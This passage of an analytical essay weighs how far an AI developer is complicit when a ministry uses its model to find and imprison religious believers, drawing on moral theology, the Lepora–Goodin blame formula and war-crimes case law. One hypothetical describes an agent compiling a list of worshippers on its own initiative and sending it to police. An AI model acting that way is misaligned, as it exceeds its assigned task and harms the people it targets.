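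If causal distance depends on human choices, more steps do not necessarily mean more distance. Software cannot make a free and informed choice in Hart and Honoré's sense, so it cannot break the causal chain. A photographer who does not know what the pictures are for cannot break it either. Software agents may also replace translators and clerks who could have refused to help or warned a family. An officer who approves 400 computer-drafted detention papers in an afternoon is hardly making an informed decision about each prisoner. The senior officials who ordered the operation still chose freely and remain the principal wrongdoers, but fewer people now stand between the developer's product and its victims.

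Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for tracing responsibility through AI systems without making them legal persons. In their example, a user asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, the user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool.

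Under their method, courts examine three features of an AI system after harm has occurred. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They then use a graph of the interactions between people, organisations and AI systems to help divide culpability among developers, companies that adapt or deploy the system, and users.

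In the ministry's case, the graph could usefully separate the developer's model from a contractor's software that chose whom to match. The first two proxies are much less informative. An agent that persistently pursues the ministry's goal is evidence of what the ministry wants, because the same agent would pursue a hospital's goal just as persistently. An agent might be able to predict from the files that believers will go to prison, but this does not mean that anyone at the developer foresaw it, especially if the agent runs on a closed network. Otherwise, a company would look guiltier simply for building a more capable model. At most, the agent's ability to predict the harm suggests that the company could have designed it to refuse or raise an alarm, which might support a claim of negligence but does not establish that the company knew.

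The developer's safeguards are better evidence. If the developer trained its agents not to sort people by religion and the ministry found a way round that training, the training counts in the developer's favour. If the developer removed the safeguard at the ministry's request, the removal would be evidence of what it knew, like the deleted contract clause.

Krook would go further and create strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Strict liability requires no guilty mind, so a conviction would not show that the developer was complicit in persecution.

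Both proposals are most useful when no human chose the harmful act, but in this case the ministry's officials want the arrests. Suppose instead that the ministry asked only for a survey of religious buildings, and the agent compiled a list of worshippers on its own initiative and sent it to the police. The developer's design decisions would then matter much more, and the developer might well be to blame for building a careless agent. But any arrests the police made using the list would again be their own choice.

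## How can degrees of contribution be compared?

Two developers can both be accomplices to the same persecution without being equally to blame. One may have translated a few letters for a customer it never identified, while the other built a search system for the ministry responsible. Catholic moral theologians were comparing how much blame different accomplices deserve centuries ago. More recently, the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin have offered a formula for this comparison.

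### Formal and material cooperation

In moral theology, "cooperation" means involvement in someone else's wrong. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian, called it formal if the helper "concurs in the bad will of the other" and material if the helper contributes to the bad action without sharing the intention. Albino Barrera notes that Liguori usually gets credit for the principle, but Flannery points out in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (2021) that he took the distinction from earlier writers.

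Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation is permissible on three conditions: the helper's act must not be wrong in itself, the helper must have a decent reason for it, and that reason must be strong enough given how serious the wrong is and how closely the helper contributes to it. National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* uses abortion, which Catholic teaching condemns, to illustrate closeness. Someone who delivers telephone books gives only remote help to a caller who uses one to arrange an abortion, while a nurse in the operating room gives proximate help.

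Theologians accept that nobody can avoid material cooperation altogether. Germain Grisez, in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others’ Wrongdoing*, observes that grocers cooperate with gluttony and letter carriers with pornography. *Cooperation with Evil*, a Catholic bioethics briefing, describes a case closer to supplying a general-purpose model, in which a company sells instruments to a large hospital, knowing that doctors will use them in both legitimate and immoral procedures. A developer that sells the ministry a standard subscription and wants only the fee also cooperates materially.

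But a helper can share an aim without liking it. Grisez imagines Christine, who manages a temporary staffing agency. A client wants the agency to provide prostitutes along with other workers, so she arranges for an escort service to supply them and passes on the bills. She finds the prostitution repugnant, but she cooperates formally because she intends the escort service to supply the prostitutes so that she can keep the contract. A developer would be in Christine's position if it refused to sort people by religion itself but found the ministry a contractor who would.

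Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil*, adds that formal cooperation includes intending someone's wrongful preparation for a further wrong. Compiling a register of believers for the detention unit is such preparation. If the developer wants the register to be complete, it shares in that wrong even if it hopes nobody will be arrested.

Staff can also slide from material into formal cooperation. Grisez describes Helen, a secretary who types letters containing her employer's lies. At first she only corrects the grammar, but once she suggests a change that makes a lie more credible, she is cooperating formally. A support engineer who begins by fixing login problems and ends by tuning the software to miss fewer believers has done much the same.

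The scheme is still in use. In their *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025), the US Catholic bishops tell staff to keep relieving the pain of a patient who intends to die by refusing food and drink, while avoiding "immoral cooperation" with the suicide. In *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, Rubio (2022) wants to keep the scheme but balance its tolerance of material cooperation with a duty to resist.

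For most suppliers, the judgment depends on whether the reason for helping is strong enough, and Liguori gave little guidance on that. Grisez complains that Liguori's formula leaves out the number of victims, the helper's certainty about the facts and the example set to others. The formula also doesn't explain how to compare the reasons for helping with the reasons against. Most of a developer's contracts would fall somewhere between the telephone book and the operating theatre, and the words "remote" and "proximate" do little to distinguish the many cases in that range.

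### A low threshold for complicity

Lepora once gave a medical talk in a poor country at war. Afterwards, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when raping, and she said yes. Hugo Slim, reviewing *On Complicity and Compromise* in Ethics & International Affairs, writes that the book grew out of her doubts about this answer, which might have protected a victim from disease but might also have made Lepora complicit in the rape.

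In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. The helper must contribute voluntarily and must know, or be culpable for not knowing, that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. Unlike Kutz's theory, theirs does not require the helper to share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in. For example, someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door for his troop's project contributes to the project without joining the troop.

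Someone over this threshold has "a case to answer", but may be able to answer it. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024), which applies the theory to fertility clinics, explains that the blame is only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the helper but other considerations may outweigh it.

Lepora and Goodin's main case is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the genocide of 1994. The forces that had carried out the genocide controlled the camps and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies worked through the leaders of these forces, and the UN refugee agency had them draw up the food distribution lists, which made the food easy to steal. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were complicit in the abuse of the refugees but were still right to bring medical help at the height of a cholera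 epidemic. They are much more willing to weigh benefits against complicity than Margalit, who rejects rotten compromises except to prevent much worse cruelty.

### The factors and the formula

Lepora and Goodin grade blame by how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is, how much the helper contributed and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Badness is a property of the wrong, not of the person who commits it. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because only Jim acted under duress. By the same reasoning, a ministry officer's fear of his superiors might excuse him, but it would not excuse the developer.

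A helper's responsibility depends on voluntariness, knowledge of the contribution and knowledge that the other person's act is wrong, and a helper who lacks any of the three bears no blame. Knowledge here includes whatever the helper could and should have found out, but not facts that were impossible to discover. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

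The most mathematical part of contribution is what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. It is the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the help is necessary. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the ministry will find believers through informers, a 30 per cent chance that clerks will do it by hand, and a 20 per cent chance that it will rely on the model. The model is necessary only in the last case, so its centrality is 0.2. The calculation uses what the helper could have expected beforehand. A back-up assassin who never has to fire still contributes, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. This makes the theory stricter than Gardner's, under which a developer is not complicit in an arrest if the officers threw its translation away.

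The other parts of the contribution are easier to state than to measure:

- Proximity depends on how many more choices and chance events must occur before the wrong does.
- Irreversibility matters because an early act can lock in everything that follows.
- Timing matters because even help after the event can sustain a continuing practice. Someone who condones today's abuse may make tomorrow's easier.
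- Planning role separates people who help make the plan from those who merely follow it. Of two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one may have helped conceive the project and the other may be doing a technical job for pay.
- Responsiveness is the extent to which helpers watch how the plan is going and adjust their work to make it succeed.

Shared purpose is also a matter of degree. It depends on how far the two parties' aims overlap, how strongly the helper holds the shared aim and whether the helper acts on it.

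The book states the general rule in words, as a function of the four factors. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the arithmetic:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Because responsibility multiplies both terms, a helper without responsibility bears no blame. A helper who does not share the purpose can still be to blame through the first term. On a literal reading of the formula, someone who shares the ministry's purpose is also to blame even if their help could never have made any difference, although Lepora and Goodin do not regard that person as complicit. The formula therefore applies only to people who have already passed the threshold.

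### Three ways of supplying the ministry

Suppose the ministry could obtain the model in three ways. In the first, an officer opens a consumer account under a false name and pastes in believers' letters for translation. The developer's monitoring raises one alert, which nobody follows up. In the second, the ministry signs an ordinary contract for "document services", and the developer has read press reports about the prisons. In the third, the developer's engineers work with the detention unit to build a system that matches the names in the letters against residence records, and they install it on the ministry's computers.

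All the numbers in the table are invented. Badness and shared purpose run from 0 to 10, and everything else runs from 0 to 1. Reagle's summary does not specify how the smaller parts combine, so the following rules are assumptions. Responsibility is the product of its three parts, because there is no blame if any of them is missing. Contribution is centrality multiplied by the average of proximity, irreversibility and role in the plan, so that help that could never make a difference scores zero. "Role in the plan" combines planning role and responsiveness, and timing is left out because all the help comes before the arrests.

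| Invented scores | Anonymous account | Ordinary contract | Custom build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Voluntariness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the contribution | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Knowledge that the persecution is wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Responsibility** (product of the three rows above) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Centrality | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Proximity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
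| Irreversibility | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Role in the plan | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average of the three rows above | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Contribution** (centrality × average) | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| **Shared purpose** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Blame** | 0.015 | 0.48 | 6 |

The first term is 0.1 × 10 × 0.015 = 0.015 for the anonymous account and 0.6 × 10 × 0.08 = 0.48 for the ordinary contract. The second term is zero for both, so these are also their totals. For the custom build, the first term is 1 × 10 × 0.4 = 4 and the second, for shared purpose, is 1 × 2 = 2, giving a total of 6.

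The ordinary contract scores 32 times as high as the anonymous account. Responsibility accounts for a factor of six, centrality for a factor of four, and the developer's role in the plan for the small remainder. Proximity makes no difference because in all three cases an officer reads the model's output and then signs an order. The custom build scores 12.5 times as high as the contract, and no single factor dominates that difference.

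Knowledge can change the ranking more than any other factor. If the ministry had told the engineers that the system was for tracing missing persons, and they could not have discovered the truth, their responsibility would be zero and the custom build would fall from first place to last. It would stay first if the shared purpose were removed, with a score of 4, or if its centrality were cut to that of the anonymous account, with a score of 2.4. Knowledge matters this much partly because the formula multiplies everything else by responsibility. But if the developer learned who was behind the anonymous account and kept serving it, the account's score would rise tenfold to only 0.15, still well below the contract's.

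One could object that the custom build does not belong in the table. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin treat people who jointly commit a wrong as co-principals, who bear full responsibility for it. Reagle counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people, but he counts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as only a contributor.

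Reagle's classification is plausible if the wrong is the tracking itself, which the consultants helped to set up, but less plausible if the wrong is imprisonment. Lepora and Goodin say that Zaire's government let the Rwandan forces cross the border with heavy weapons and helped them buy more, but they call it a collaborator rather than a co-principal because it did not itself use refugees as shields. By that standard, the engineers contribute to the imprisonment but do not commit it.

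### Counting the same fact twice

The custom build scores high partly because the engineers worked with the detention unit. Their meetings with the unit gave them knowledge, a role in the plan and perhaps a shared purpose, and the formula adds to their blame for each. Counting these separately is partly fair, since a person can know about a plan without helping to make it. But a critic whose only evidence is the meetings should not treat it as three separate findings. How much tailoring a product reveals about its maker's knowledge is a separate question.

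Probability can also be counted twice. Lepora and Goodin give weight to proximity because a long chain of later events makes it less certain that the help will lead to the wrong. Centrality already weights each path by its probability, so a remote helper's contribution may be reduced twice for the same uncertainty. Irreversibility raises a similar problem, because an act that locks in later steps also makes the wrong more likely. Lepora and Goodin warn that several of these factors may interact.

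Proximity could escape this objection if distance mattered for its own sake, but *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* gives a reason to doubt that it does. In the article's example, Stringer either shoots Mouzone himself or brings about the killing through Omar, who acts freely. The article argues that using Omar does not in itself make Stringer any less to blame. However, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, and most developers want no such outcome, so the argument applies more readily to the custom build than to the consumer account.

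To test how much the overlaps matter, we can drop shared purpose and measure contribution by centrality alone. The scores become 0.05, 1.2 and 5. The order is the same, but the custom build is now 100 times as blameworthy as the anonymous account, down from 400 times. The double counting therefore doesn't change the ranking, but it does make the ratios unreliable.

### A tiny share in a vast wrong

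Because the formula multiplies badness by contribution, a small contribution to a great wrong can score higher than a large contribution to a lesser one. Suppose that wrongly jailing one person has a badness of 1 and jailing 10,000 people has a badness of 10,000. A fully informed developer who contributes 0.001 to the mass arrests scores 10, while one who contributes 0.5 to the single arrest scores 0.5.

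This seems reasonable if 0.001 stands for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the software decides whether all 10,000 people go to prison. On average, that puts ten people's freedom at stake, which is a serious risk to take for a subscription fee. It seems much less reasonable if the software only saves officers a few minutes on each case and can't affect anyone's fate. Its centrality is then zero, and so is its score, however large the persecution. A critic therefore has to explain what the centrality figure measures before multiplying it by the scale of the persecution.

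Lepora and Goodin think contributions that look very small are often larger. In an ordinary bombing raid, they argue, each pilot's bombs usually kill some people whom no other bombs would have killed. Kutz's example of Dresden is harder for their view, but they reply that each pilot could still have made the difference in some possible course of events, and that the pilots' actions together made up the wrongful act.

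*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* describes Kutz as probably the best known of the philosophers who give less weight to causal share. The formula could reflect their view only through shared purpose, which it handles badly because it doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness. It therefore adds the same amount whether a developer eagerly helps to jail 10,000 people or a single person.

Because the second term isn't multiplied by badness, the result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If badness in the table ran from 0 to 100 and shared purpose still ran from 0 to 10, the custom build would score 40 + 2, and shared purpose would account for about a twentieth of its blame instead of a third, even though the facts would be the same. Multiplying the second term by badness would fix this but would change Lepora and Goodin's formula.

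A single score also merges the scope of blame (what people are to blame for) with its degree (how much they are to blame). Collins and de Haan separate the two in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* and argue that scope grows with shared intentions, influence on one another and common knowledge. A developer slightly to blame for thousands of imprisonments might get the same score as one gravely to blame for a single imprisonment, though the two would owe very different apologies.

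### What the numbers add

Ranking the three ways of supplying the ministry doesn't require a formula. In every row of the table, the custom build scores at least as high as the ordinary contract, and the contract scores at least as high as the anonymous account. Any method that assigns more blame for more knowledge, more contribution and more shared purpose will therefore rank them in that order.

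Numerical scores are least reliable when the factors conflict, which is when they would be most useful. Suppose one developer knows exactly what the ministry is doing but gives it only marginal help, while another gives vital help but has only been careless about the facts. With badness at 10 and no shared purpose, the knowing developer might have a responsibility of 1 and a contribution of 0.05, for a score of 0.5. The careless developer might have a responsibility of 0.2 and a contribution of 0.4, for a score of 0.8. If the careless developer's responsibility is 0.1 instead, its score drops to 0.4 and the order reverses. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show a company was 20 per cent responsible rather than 10.

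More rigorous mathematics does not remove this difficulty. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) measures blame by how much an agent's choice affected the outcome compared with the alternatives, and reduces it if the better alternative was costly. This definition has fewer overlapping parts than Lepora and Goodin's formula, and it accounts for what refusing would have cost the developer. But it includes a number that sets how much the cost matters, and the paper describes the size of the reduction as "somewhat subjective".

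Grisez makes the more basic objection that the goods and harms at stake in a decision to help have no common unit, so it is hopeless to add them up. He thinks one can only set out the reasons on each side and judge which set makes the stronger argument as a whole. He objects to weighing benefits against harms, but the badness factor needs a common unit too, and there is no obvious way to measure a year in prison against the closure of a village's only meeting house.

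Lepora and Goodin present their formula as a decision heuristic in their book's abstract and do not claim great precision for it. Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky" but still expects it to help people think through their predicaments. It can help without any arithmetic. Stanbury and colleagues, for example, consider a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises unproven extras and urges its doctors to use them routinely. They ask whether the extras cause harm, whether the doctor knows about the policy and how much the clinic depends on its doctors to carry it out. They conclude that the doctor is complicit, because most of the extras cannot be offered without a doctor. The same questions apply to the ministry's contract, where the difficult one is how far the detention unit depends on the model.

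## What have courts required of suppliers accused of aiding international crimes?

A criminal court has to convict or acquit, so it must decide the minimum help and state of mind required for a conviction. Courts began to set those minimums for suppliers in trials of German businessmen after the Second World War. Later tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone turned them into a general test. The International Criminal Court tries only people, not companies, so if the ministry's case came before it, the defendants would be the developer's executives or engineers.

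### Gas, loans and donations

Bruno Tesch owned Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm in Hamburg. It was the sole agent east of the Elbe for Zyklon B, a prussic-acid gas sold for killing lice. Its customers included the SS, which used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas knowing how the SS used it. Some later judgments wrongly place the trial at Nuremberg.

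According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the court's legal adviser told its members they had to be sure that Allied nationals had been killed with the gas, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. The prosecution did not have to prove that the accused wanted those deaths. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if the seller knew something about the other use, but the court convicted Tesch. A general-purpose AI developer might make the same argument.

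Most of the trial was about what Tesch and Weinbacher knew. A bookkeeper said he had read a travel report in which Tesch described meeting army leaders who planned to kill Jews with prussic acid, and offering to train SS men to do it. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that people were being gassed. Tesch denied everything. There was no direct evidence against Weinbacher. The prosecution pointed out that he ran the firm when Tesch travelled, for up to 200 days a year, and that by early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons a month. His lawyer replied that killing people takes much less gas than killing insects, so Weinbacher would have learned nothing from the quantities. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged, despite a plea that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch.

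Drosihn was acquitted. The legal adviser had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries. One of the developer's engineers who hears about the prisons but has no say over the ministry's account is in much the same position.

In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the I.G. Farben defendants of charges over the supply of Zyklon B. The chemical group owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company that controlled the gas, and three of the defendants sat on a Degesch supervisory body. The tribunal found no proof that they knew what the SS was doing with the gas. It reasoned that even someone who knew of large shipments to the camps could have put them down to the obvious need for insecticide in crowded huts. It convicted 13 of the 23 defendants of other crimes, including plunder and the use of slave labour.

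On that reasoning, the tonnage alone should not have been enough to convict Weinbacher. The verdicts are compatible if the Hamburg court believed the witnesses against Tesch and thought that the deputy in a small firm must have known what its owner knew, while members of a distant supervisory board would hear less. For a developer, the comparison suggests that heavy use by a ministry is weak evidence of knowledge by itself, since immigration offices also translate many letters for ordinary reasons. Whether the developer knew depends on who saw the account and what else they had been told.

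Courts found it harder to judge people who supplied money than people who supplied gas. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) summarise the trial of Friedrich Flick, a steel magnate, and five colleagues at Nuremberg between April and December 1947. Flick and his associate Otto Steinbrinck had belonged to a circle of businessmen who gave large sums each year to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The tribunal convicted both men for these payments and thought it did not matter whether the SS had spent the money on salaries or on lethal gas.

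In 1949 the American tribunal in the Ministries Case acquitted Karl Rasche of the Dresdner Bank over loans his bank had made to SS enterprises that used forced labour. The judges found that he must have known what the loans were for, but they reasoned that a bank sells credit as a merchant sells any other commodity, and that such a loan might be immoral without being a crime. They convicted him on other charges, of plunder and membership in the SS.

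In the same judgment, the tribunal convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, vice-president of Germany's central bank. He had supervised the receipt and conversion of valuables that the SS took from murdered prisoners. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later quoted the finding that Puhl was no "mere messenger or businessman", since he had gone beyond his ordinary duties to have the matter handled in secret.

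Rasche's acquittal is the post-war precedent most favorable to a developer that sells an ordinary subscription knowing exactly how the customer will use it. It is hard to reconcile with Tesch's conviction at Hamburg, because Tesch also sold a commodity that his customer could use lawfully. Causal distance alone does not explain the difference, because Flick was convicted for donations, which, like a loan and unlike gas, had to be turned into something else before they could harm anyone. Perhaps the judges thought a gift to Himmler showed support for the SS in a way that a commercial loan did not. A model's output resembles the gas more than a loan does, at least when an officer reads a matched name off the screen and sends a car to the address.

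### A substantial effect

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew these cases together in 1998, in its judgment on Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander who had interrogated a woman while another man raped her. It defined aiding and abetting as practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, given by someone who knows that it assists the crime. The help need not be indispensable. The tribunal for Rwanda adopted this point in its Bagilishema judgment, which the Case Matrix Network quotes. So the fact that the ministry could have had the letters translated by hand would not be a defence for the developer's executives, though it might affect how substantial their help was judged to be.

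Courts have set no numerical threshold for "substantial" assistance. The fullest discussion is in the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who armed rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone in return for diamonds. The rebels terrorised civilians as a strategy. In September 2013 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld his conviction, holding that the test for assistance is its effect on the crimes, not how it was given.

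The judges listed earlier convictions to show how varied such help can be. Some involved guns and vehicles, but others involved drafting laws, identifying a victim as a member of the targeted group, or working with the police to maintain a system of unlawful arrests. One post-war defendant, Klingelhoefer, had located lists of Communists and handed them over. The judges added that accountants, architects and dentists can have a substantial effect through their professional work. The ministry wants the model to do similar work, finding names and keeping a detention system running. However, most of those convicted were officials or officers who took part in the persecution from inside, so their cases show that paperwork can be enough for a conviction, but not that supplying software as an outside vendor would be.

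The judges also assessed Taylor's help as a whole, rejecting the argument that each act had to be substantial on its own. A prosecutor could likewise add together the small requests a service handled, such as two years of translations, matches and drafts, even though one translated sermon may hardly affect anything.

Taylor's lawyers argued that the help had to reach the person who physically committed the crime and be used in committing it. The court disagreed, holding that it was enough that the supplies had sustained the rebels' ability to carry out their campaign. If the same approach applied to the ministry, a prosecutor would not have to match each of the model's answers to a particular prisoner, but would still have to show that the model substantially helped the detentions.

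Taylor supplied things other than weapons, including satellite phones. Because a commander can use a phone to coordinate an attack on a village or to arrange a doctor's visit, it is one of the closest parallels in the case law to a general-purpose model. Just Security's *The Charles Taylor Appeal & The Scope of Accomplice Liability* explains that the court counted even "neutral" assistance, but only if it had a substantial effect on the crimes. Under the article's analysis, liability would become more likely as help moves from humanitarian aid through dual-use equipment to weapons.

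The court left suppliers some protection. It said that when a crime is an isolated act, the many other possible uses of what was supplied may show that the supplier was not sufficiently connected to the crime, but a campaign against a civilian population is different. The developer could rely on this passage if one officer, acting on his own initiative, used the model to find a preacher and then beat him up. The passage would help much less if the ministry jailed believers as a matter of policy and routinely used the model to do it.

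### Must the help be aimed at the crime?

Momčilo Perišić was chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army, which supplied soldiers, weapons and training to the Bosnian Serb army while that army shelled Sarajevo and later carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of aiding those crimes, but its appeals judges acquitted him in February 2013. They held that help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that when the helper is remote from them, the court must separately examine whether the help was so directed.

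*Specific direction*, a collection of extracts kept by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor, sets out the reasoning. General assistance that could serve both lawful and unlawful activities is usually not enough to prove specific direction. The volume of the help and the helper's knowledge of the crimes can be evidence of specific direction, but neither is enough by itself. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities, and the judges saw no proof that Perišić had directed his help at the atrocities.

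Under this rule, the ministry's contract for "document services" would be fairly safe for the developer's executives, even if they knew about the prisons, because they could say they had helped an office that also investigates burglaries. They would be at greater risk if their engineers had built a system with the detention unit. The rule also addresses a real worry about prosecuting too widely. States often arm allies whose soldiers commit some crimes, and few people want every minister responsible to face trial.

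Still, remoteness is a poor guide to a supplier's responsibility. The Perišić judges mentioned distance in space and time, and cited a case in which six months had passed between the unloading of some weapons and an attack. A model may answer the ministry within seconds from a data centre on another continent. It is then far away in space but very close in time, and we learn little from either distance about what the developer was helping to do.

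The judges who required specific direction tried to reconcile the Zyklon B case with that rule by citing evidence that the defendants had arranged for SS men to learn how to kill people with gas in confined spaces. Arranging such training would certainly be help aimed at murder. But the legal adviser in Hamburg had asked the court to find only that the defendants supplied the gas and knew it would be used to kill people, not that they arranged any training. One SS witness who had attended Tesch's course also said that somebody else taught him to gas prisoners. The conviction is therefore at best uncertain support for requiring specific direction.

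In September 2013 the judges in Taylor's case refused to adopt the specific direction rule, finding no basis for it in customary international law (rules that bind states because states follow them as law). Opinio Juris' *The SCSL’s Incoherent — and Selective — Analysis of Custom* (2013) criticized how they reached this finding, and Fielding (2013) argued that their remarks on specific direction were not binding because the result did not depend on them.

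The Yugoslav tribunal abandoned its own Perišić rule in January 2014, in Šainović, a case about the expulsion of Kosovo Albanians. One defendant, Vladimir Lazarević, commanded troops in Kosovo and inspected them regularly, but the trial judges had not placed him at the scene of the crimes. The parties disagreed about whether this made him "remote". The appeals judges, with one dissent, reviewed the earlier cases and customary law and "unequivocally" rejected the Perišić approach. They returned to requiring that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the accused knew it was assisting the crime.

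Perišić stayed free, but in 2015 the tribunal ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, partly because the judges who acquitted them had required specific direction. Both were convicted in 2021. At these tribunals, a supplier may still escape liability if its product had little effect on the crimes or if it did not know it was aiding them, but no longer just because the product also served lawful purposes.

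### Knowledge or purpose

Courts in these cases have not required the accused to be certain that their acts would assist a crime. In Taylor, awareness of a "substantial likelihood" was enough, although awareness of a mere risk was not. According to Just Security, it made no difference whether the helper desperately hoped the crimes would not happen. Taylor had received daily briefings from his security adviser, and UN bodies and human rights groups had publicly condemned the rebels.

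The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute is worded differently. Under article 25(3)(c), a helper is liable if they assist "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". An executive who sells to the ministry for money, and who knows about the detentions but is indifferent to them, would seem to fall outside those words.

The natural argument for a strict reading is that the drafters could have used the word "knowledge" in 25(3)(c), as they did in 25(3)(d), but did not. Summers reaches a similar result through article 30, the statute's general rule on the mental element, under which a person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it. Together with the American Model Penal Code, whose language on accomplices is similar, this definition suggests that helping must be the accomplice's conscious object.

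Article 30 also supplies the best argument on the other side. Under it, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". If a commander can intend deaths in this sense without wanting them, it seems odd to require that the person who sold him the fuel wanted them. *Scheffer Talisman Brief* (Scheffer, 2026), written for a suit over an oil company's conduct in Sudan, adds that an intent standard would erase distinctions that the statute draws between forms of participation. David Scheffer led the American delegation when states negotiated the statute, and argues that they did not draft article 25(3)(c) to restate customary law. If so, its wording is weak evidence that custom requires purpose.

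But article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and the word "purpose" seems to provide otherwise. There is also a reason to require a more culpable state of mind for helpers than for killers, since help can be innocent in itself. The knowledge reading fits better with how we judge callous suppliers, but it gives the word "purpose" little effect.

van Sliedregt and Popova offer a way between the two. They argue that the helper does not have to share the principal wrongdoer's intent. On a reading of this kind, the purpose concerns the helping and not the crime. An engineer who adjusts the matching software so that the detention unit can find believers more easily has the purpose of making the unit's work easier, even if the engineer would be relieved to hear that every prisoner had escaped.

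The court moved towards this reading in 2016, when it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, and several associates of offences involving bribed witnesses. The trial judges said that the helper must act with the aim of facilitating the offence, and that knowing one's conduct will assist is not enough. This aim relates to the helper's own assistance, not to the principal's offence. The judges also did not require the help to be "substantial", so prosecutors may have to prove less about the amount of help but more about the helper's state of mind. Ventura (2020) credits the trial judgment with clarifying the mental element. But the case concerned false testimony, and a future court might hesitate to apply the judgment unchanged to a company that supplies a persecutor.

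The dispute over the purpose requirement may matter less for someone who helps a group. Article 25(3)(d) covers any other intentional contribution to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and knowing that the group intends to commit the crime is enough. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* suggests that softening the purpose requirement may make little practical difference to arms suppliers, and criticizes people outside the court for often treating 25(3)(c) as its only rule on complicity. In 2014 the court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under the part of 25(3)(d) based on knowledge, partly for his role in supplying weapons for an attack on a village. It required a significant contribution to the crimes themselves, not just to the group's general activities.

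National courts can apply their own rules. In 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases ruled on Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its Syrian plant running. The court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need only know that the principals are committing or about to commit them, and that the help facilitates them. Lafarge's commercial motive was no defence. The ruling allowed the complicity investigation to continue and was not a conviction, but it shows that a supplier can be complicit under some national laws without meeting the International Criminal Court's purpose requirement. In civil suits, including those against IBM and Cisco, American judges have disagreed about whether to require purpose or only knowledge.

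These later rulings have buried specific direction without settling the choice between knowledge and purpose. The answer still depends on which court is asking.

### The ministry under each standard

Suppose the ministry's detentions amount to crimes against humanity and the model has had a substantial effect on them. Whether an executive could be convicted then depends on what that executive knew and was trying to do. The table gives the likely result under the knowledge standard, the Bemba reading of purpose, and the strictest reading of purpose, which requires the helper to want the crime itself.

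| The executive's position | Knowledge | Purpose to assist | Purpose that the crime occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that some customers somewhere will misuse the model | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knows that the detention unit relies on the service, and renews the contract for the fee | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Has the matching software tuned so that the unit finds more believers, in order to keep the account | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
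| Does the same because they want the believers in prison | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The standards differ over the renewed contract. The executive knows what the service does for the detention unit but is indifferent to whether the unit uses it for detentions or parking fines. That indifference is no defence under Šainović, but it probably is under article 25(3)(c), unless the prosecutor can show from emails or product decisions that the executive meant to make the detentions easier. Judges can infer purpose from knowledge, and the inference is stronger when a feature has no other plausible use, but a translation service has many other uses.

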